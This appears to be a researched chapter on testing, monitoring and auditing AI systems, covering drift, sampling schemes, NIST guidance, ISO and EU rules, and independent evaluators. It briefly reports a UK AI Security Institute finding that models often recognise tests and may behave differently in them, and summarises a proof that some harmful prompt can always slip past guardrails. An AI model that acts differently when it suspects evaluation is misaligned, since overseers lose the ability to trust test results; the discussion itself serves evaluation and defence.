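Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Companies that offer models over the internet can replace them, and a new version may fail on cases that the old one handled. An operator can also change the system by editing its instructions or moving a threshold. Each change calls for at least a partial retest.

Users' behavior also changes. Clerks who have seen the software succeed for months may stop checking it, and tenants may learn which words get a quick reply. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Wani, 2026) describes how hard it is to get lasting findings from randomized trials when the technology changes quickly and more people adopt it. METR had this problem when some developers refused to work without AI.

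Even if the software and its users stay the same, the inputs can change, as when the housing office starts to receive more emails in Spanish, which its software handles less well. In other cases, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, as when a new law turns a routine question about rent into a complaint.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often identify a situation as a possible test. Their behavior in a test may therefore differ from their behavior in ordinary use.

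### How many outputs to check

Weather services score every hurricane forecast, but an office has to pay someone to check each email, so it can check only a sample. A simple monitoring scheme has four steps:

1. Each month, the office draws outputs at random. It includes emails that the software labeled "not a complaint", since otherwise it would never find a missed one.
2. A clerk labels each email without seeing the software's answer.
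3. The office counts the disagreements and compares the number with an alarm level that it chose in advance.
4. If the count reaches that level, the office checks more emails to confirm the problem, looks for its cause and decides whether to stop using the software for some or all emails.

Suppose the tested error rate is 2% and the office wants to notice a rise to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a month when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm when the rate has doubled. The standard formula for the number of checks is:

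n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

Both 1.645, which corresponds to the 5%, and 0.842, which corresponds to the 80%, come from the bell curve. The formula is an approximation. An exact calculation with whole numbers of errors gives about 425 checks, with an alarm at 14 errors. In a sample of that size, the office would expect 8.5 errors at an error rate of 2% and 17 at 4%.

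With only 100 checks and an alarm at five errors, the chance of a false alarm would still be about 5%, but the chance of noticing the rise would fall to 37%. Repeating the checks monthly helps if the rise lasts, because two samples of 425 have a 96% chance of producing at least one alarm. But it also adds false alarms, and the office has a 46% chance of at least one over a year with no change.

These figures are based on an original error rate of exactly 2%. If that rate came from 4 errors in a test of 200 emails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so the software may have had a 4% error rate all along. To compare two measured rates with the same chances of error, the office would need about 900 emails in the original test and another 900 later.

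The clerk's mistakes can look like drift. If the clerk catches every error but also wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs, a true error rate of 2% will appear to be about 4%. A second clerk should therefore review the cases where the first disagrees with the system. An overall sample can also miss a rise in errors within a small group. If 5% of emails are in Polish and their error rate rises from 2% to 6%, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%. The office would need a separate sample of Polish emails to notice the change.

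### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of AI security. The proof, by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, concerns attackers who write prompts to get around a system's guardrails. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument has four steps:

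1. For any forbidden prompt, consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always add harmless text to one. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the guardrails could prove the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt for which it found a proof.
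4. That program needs to store the number n only once, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that supposedly only longer programs can print. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails can't prove any such statement.

Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. Vassilev first assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. A second version of the argument covers real systems, which limit prompt length, and assumes that they have far fewer rules than possible prompts.

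The conclusion also needs a link between proving statements about a prompt and blocking it. The contradiction concerns program length, and guardrails can block a prompt without proving anything about that. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would block every harmful prompt, though it would be useless. Vassilev also cites practical evidence that guardrails fail, from a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

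The guardrail result is about security, not accuracy. It gives no failure rate, and one successful attack among trillions of possible prompts would not measurably change how often ordinary users get a right answer. Vassilev also proves that there are truths an AI system can never prove, but not that any of them would come up in a test or in an office's emails.

NIST advises having red teams continually search for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one they find, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Random sampling can't replace that search, because a monthly sample of 425 outputs has about a 0.04% chance of including an attack that occurs once in a million requests.

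## Written standards, independent auditors and certificates

An office that monitors its own software can see how it collected each figure, but someone reading another organization's accuracy figure has to trust both the test method and the people who ran the test. Published standards deal mainly with the method, and few set a minimum accuracy.

### NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests

NIST AI 800-2 gives guidance on testing language models with benchmarks. NIST released it as a draft on January 30, 2026, and it was still a draft in July. The guidance is voluntary and contains nine practices in three stages.

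In the first stage, testers record the purpose of the test and the ability they want to measure. They then choose benchmarks and note whether each one measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful for structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. By that standard, these benchmarks suit sorting a housing office's emails better than judging whether a reply would calm an angry tenant.

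The second stage covers the test itself. Testers decide how to word the prompts, how many times to run each question, which tools the model may use and how to score its answers. NIST offers four principles for these decisions, and they can conflict:

- Comparability means that results for different models can be compared fairly.
- External validity means that the test resembles actual use.
- Cost control limits spending on computing and staff time.
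- Performance optimization means adjusting the setup until the model does its best.

A prompt tuned for one model may show what that model can do, but it makes comparisons with models tested without a tuned prompt unfair, and ordinary users won't have the prompt. NIST considers internet access an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. Testers should also check the test for bugs before they trust its results.

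In the third stage, testers calculate confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST's separate report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, offers methods for this. Testers publish the details of the test and, where they can, the result for every question. They also limit their claims to what they tested, as in "The model answered 84% of this benchmark's legal questions correctly, with this prompt and no internet access." Claiming that "the model is 84% accurate on legal work" would extend the result to tasks, prompts and users that the test left out.

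### What commenters asked NIST to change

NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so the only public ones are those their writers released. The Princeton researchers, whose study of AI agents appears earlier, want reliability to become a fifth design principle. Princeton University's comment recommends that testers adopt the study's checks of consistency, robustness and stated confidence, and that published claims distinguish between systems that assist a person and systems that act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone.

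These additions are expensive. If a benchmark has 200 tasks that cost $2 each to run, one run costs $400, and five runs under the original conditions plus five under each of three altered conditions cost $8,000. NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a choice between cost and uncertainty, which is reasonable for a tester who wants only an average but a poor basis for claiming that an agent will succeed every time.

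The researchers also want NIST to treat transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as necessary for any safety evaluation. In transcripts from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in every model, which final accuracy scores would not have revealed.

A group of 18 civil rights and civil society organizations objected to what the first stage leaves out. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) describes applying the draft to language models that recommend homes to buyers. NFHA found that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when testers choose what to measure, and that testers could follow every practice in the draft without ever looking for discrimination.

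The organizations ask for tests of disparate treatment, meaning different outputs for identical requests from people in different protected groups, and of disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group. An accuracy score can't detect disparate treatment, because a home recommendation often has no single correct answer. A tester could instead send a model 500 pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's name and count how often it recommends different neighborhoods. But a model that samples its output may recommend different neighborhoods even when the two requests are identical. If 20% of the pairs with different names get different neighborhoods, and so do 12% of pairs of identical requests, only the difference of 8 percentage points can be attributed to the names.

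NFHA also reports that staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. Another problem it reports is that a test that uses another company's language model as a judge stops working when that company withdraws the model.

Some of the organizations' requests don't suit this document. They want NIST to require monitoring after release, but the guidance is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks. Reporting results separately for each group, however, would fit easily into the guidance's third stage. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, points to a different gap. Insurers, regulators and certifiers increasingly use evaluation results, and many of the people who read them have no technical training.

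### Guidance for outside testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of safety institutes. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. *Best Practice*, the guidance it published in July 2026, builds on NIST's draft but addresses third-party evaluators in particular.

It is more specific than the public summaries of NIST's draft on two points. Testers who let a program or a language model grade the answers should first compare its grades with people's on a representative sample. Testers should also separate the way a model produces answers from the way they grade them. The grading must be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the purpose is to measure each model's best performance. Testers who adjust a prompt or scoring guide should record each change,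 the reason for it and its effect on the results.

The guidance also says that the choice of metric depends on the client's goals. An employer that uses AI to screen applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about not interviewing weak ones. An evaluator should choose the metric before the test, since a client who sees the results first can pick the more flattering one.

The Network's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results and has no section on analyzing and reporting them. It also excludes red teaming, studies of human uplift and most of the problems specific to testing agents. An outside tester would still need something like NIST's third stage to turn a score into a claim. In Europe, the safety chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have external validity, reproducibility and internal validity, which means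 that the result isn't caused by a flaw in the test.

### ISO/IEC standards for classifiers and biometrics

ISO and IEC, the international organizations whose definition of accuracy NIST adopted, also publish testing standards. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers classifiers, which sort cases into categories. It describes how to keep test data separate from training data, which measures to calculate, and how to check whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant.

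Most of the basic measures come from a table of right and wrong answers. In the housing office's original test, the software found 44 of 50 complaints and wrongly flagged 10 other emails. Its recall, the share of complaints it found, was 88%. Its precision, the share of flagged emails that were complaints, was 44 out of 54, or 81%. The standard sets out how to calculate and report these figures, but the office must decide whether they are good enough.

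ISO/IEC 19795-1, revised in 2021, covers fingerprint, face and other biometric systems. It distinguishes three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Algorithms on stored samples | NIST's face recognition tests |
| Scenario | A complete system in a simulated setting | The Department of Homeland Security's camera tests in Maryland |
| Operational | A system in actual use | Measuring errors at a working boarding gate |

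A supplier can follow the standard properly in any of the three kinds of test, so readers learn little from the claim "tested to ISO/IEC 19795" unless the supplier names the kind. The standard also has testers count the people whom a system fails to photograph or enroll at all. Almost all of the errors in the Maryland tests were of this kind, so a report that covered only matching would have left them out.

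### Declared accuracy under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to maintain it throughout their life. Providers must declare the level and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.

The article doesn't set a required accuracy level or say which metric to use. A provider could declare 92% accuracy for software that finds rare cases, even though a program that never found one might score higher. Most providers of high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, mainly when the provider hasn't fully applied the official European standards.

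The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards. A provider that follows one gets a legal presumption of compliance once the European Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Delays in this work affected the start date of Article 15, which the Act as adopted in 2024 applied to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying that date to no later than December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A buyer should check the amended Act for the current date before treating a declared figure as a legal commitment.

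### Measuring, auditing and certifying

A measurement produces a figure, such as 184 correct answers out of 200. An audit compares evidence with a criterion and produces a finding, such as "the software meets the office's 90% accuracy requirement". A certificate is a formal statement by a certification body that a product, service or organization meets a set of criteria. It is usually valid for a limited period.

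NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. In the first, the evaluator checks whether a system performs as its developer claims. This kind is more likely to produce a yes or a no, and consumer protection law already offers remedies against false claims, but a developer that claims little will pass easily. In the second, the evaluator applies criteria that don't depend on the developer's claims.

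Even a simple criterion must specify how to account for chance. The office's software scored 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 95%. It passes if the score itself must reach 90%, but not if the whole interval must lie above 90%. With the same score, the test would need about 870 emails for the whole interval to lie above 90%.

Under the lenient rule, software with a true accuracy of only 88% has a 23% chance of passing by scoring at least 90% on 200 randomly chosen emails. In its outline for a proposed standard on testing, NIST notes that some characteristics are testable in theory but not in practice. For example, showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million trials without a failure.

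A certificate may also cover something other than accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how organizations manage AI, including how they assign responsibilities and assess risks. A company certified to it has shown an auditor that it has a system for doing this, but the certificate doesn't give an error rate for any of the company's products.

### How "tested by NIST" can become a false claim

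Suppose a company submits a face recognition algorithm to NIST and gets a good result on mugshots. Its marketing department then shortens the claim several times:

| Claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "NIST measured a false non-match rate of 0.2% for version 3 of our algorithm, on mugshots, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000." | Nothing |
| "In a NIST test, our algorithm recognized 99.8% of people." | It omits the false match rate, the kind of photo and the version |
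| "Our store cameras are 99.8% accurate, as tested by NIST." | NIST tested an algorithm on stored photos, not a camera or a store |
| "Our store cameras are NIST-certified." | NIST sets no pass mark in this program and issued no certificate |

Suppose a store with a watchlist of 10,000 people believes the third claim and buys the system as 99.8% accurate. Even if the store's cameras took pictures as good as mugshots, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 would falsely match about 9.5% of the shoppers who are not on the list, assuming independent comparisons. A store with 1,000 such shoppers a day would get about 95 false alarms daily.

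A claim may also mention NIST because a private laboratory accredited by NIST tested the product. NIST's accreditation program checks whether these laboratories are competent, but NIST does not itself test the products they evaluate.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses the test

Using an independent auditor can prevent people with a stake in the result from choosing the cases, the metric or the version of events that the public sees. It doesn't make the test more precise, since an auditor who tests a system on 200 emails has the same margin of error as the developer would.

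Suppose the company whose software is 88% accurate hires three auditors, each of whom tests it honestly on a separate random sample of 200 emails, and publishes only the best report. The chance that at least one auditor finds an accuracy of 90% or more is 54%, compared with 23% for a single audit. A reader of the published report can't detect this selection. Agreeing before the first test to publish every result would prevent it.

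*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that AI companies choose the outside firms that assess them. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by voluntary fees from companies. The memo compares this with financial auditing, in which outside firms audit company accounts under the supervision of an independent board.

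An auditor paid the same fee whatever it finds may still hope that the client will hire it again. Neutral assignment addresses this pressure, which ordinary conflict-of-interest rules miss. However, a company that dislikes the arrangement could decline to join an opt-in system. The memo also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which raises the question of who would keep the clearinghouse neutral. It recommends that Congress ensure agencies can still supervise private auditors.

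CAISI selected its own tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro and could run the model without the developer's help because its weights were public. The Federation of American Scientists therefore overstates its case when it says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies chose. The claim fits closed models better, since outsiders generally need the company's cooperation for anything beyond ordinary access.

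The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

That law's audits are also narrow, since they compare only how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. A tool that picked applicants at random would have an almost perfect ratio, close to 1, but would be useless for finding good employees. An employer could truthfully advertise an independent audit of either tool, and applicants might assume someone had checked whether it judges them correctly.

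### Access, publication and accreditation

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. NIST can measure a face recognition program's error rates without seeing its source code. An auditor needs training records and internal logs to find out whether a language model was trained on the test questions, or how many versions the developer tried before choosing one.

In September 2026, several AI companies promised such access through embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends that these evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They would examine things an accuracy test can't measure, such as how a company monitors the agents it uses internally.

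Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that evaluators' access produces useful results. The distinction in its title also applies to accuracy. An auditor could spend six months inside a company and interview everyone who built a model, but couldn't establish an error rate without suitable test cases and a reliable answer key. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators could turn access into evidence by publicly confirming or refuting a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo, which performs such evaluations itself, warns that they may achieve little if companies give evaluators too few resources or ignore their findings.

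More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, their findings and the access they received. The letter also calls for companies to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. That would help readers more than a single agreed verdict, since experts can interpret the same test differently.

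Governments don't always publish their methods either. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House announced a finished framework for testing advanced models without releasing the document or its metrics. Keeping test questions secret protects a test from contamination, but keeping the metric secret doesn't, and it prevents outsiders from working out what a good result means.

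Accreditation is meant to show that an auditor is competent and impartial. It works best where experts agree on a method, as they largely do for biometric error rates. For frontier AI, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. An accreditation body can check that a laboratory follows its procedure, but that has limited value if the procedure doesn't measure the right thing.

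### The dispute over the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members oversees the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

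The signatories and their allies disagree about how much it settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, argues that the accord has a large gap because it doesn't define who may carry out the independent assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

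The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited assessments of this kind. Rules requiring accredited assessors would probably bring it business, which is a reason to be cautious about the remedy. Desai also concedes that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers. But other sources also point to the gap. The AI Evaluator Forum had asked for rules on ownership, payment and other business 11 days before the signing, and the accord as Mascellino describes it contains none of them.

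The accord concerns controls, not accuracy. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as intended without measuring how often its model gives a correct answer. A company that cited such a finding as proof that its product is accurate would make the same mistake as the store camera company.

In one of the first arrangements under the accord, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including Apollo Research and METR, and presented them as fulfilling its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the accord. But he argues that they fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly asks whether Anthropic's arrangements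 will lead to meaningful oversight.

### What an accuracy audit must state

NIST has begun to standardize how companies describe AI systems to the public. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, published a draft for NIST in July. For an accuracy audit, a reader needs at least the following items, shown here as they might appear in a report on the housing office's software:

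| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, complaint threshold 0.5, default settings |
| Claim and criterion | Finds at least 85% of complaints; the office set this level before the test |
| Test cases | 200 emails drawn at random from those received in 2025; 50 are complaints |
| Secrecy | The developer never received these emails |
| Answer key | Two clerks labeled every email separately and discussed any disagreements |
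| Errors | Missed 6 of 50 complaints; wrongly flagged 10 of 150 other emails |
| Uncertainty | Miss rate 12% (95% interval 6% to 24%); false alarm rate 7% (4% to 12%) |
| Repeated runs | Three runs; the software gave every email the same label each time |
| Groups | Separate error counts for English and Spanish emails |
| Finding | The score meets the criterion, but the interval includes miss rates above 15% |
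| Not tested | Photos, messages from the online form, and how clerks use the results |
| Auditor | The office paid a fixed fee; the auditor has no business with the developer and chose the emails |
| Access and publication | The auditor ran the software itself and could publish without approval; this was the only audit |
| Expiry | Valid for version 2.1 only; repeat after any update or change in the kind of emails |

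An audit must report more results to support broader claims. If the software gives a confidence figure that clerks will rely on, the report needs a calibration result. If a language model graded the answers, the report needs the rate at which people disagreed with the grades.

Error counts are more useful than a single percentage because other offices can apply them to their own mix of emails. Suppose a second office gets 1,000 emails a month, of which only 100 are complaints. At the same error rates, the software would find 88 complaints and wrongly flag 60 other emails. Its accuracy would be 93%, slightly higher than in the audit, but only 59% of flagged emails would be complaints, down from 81%.
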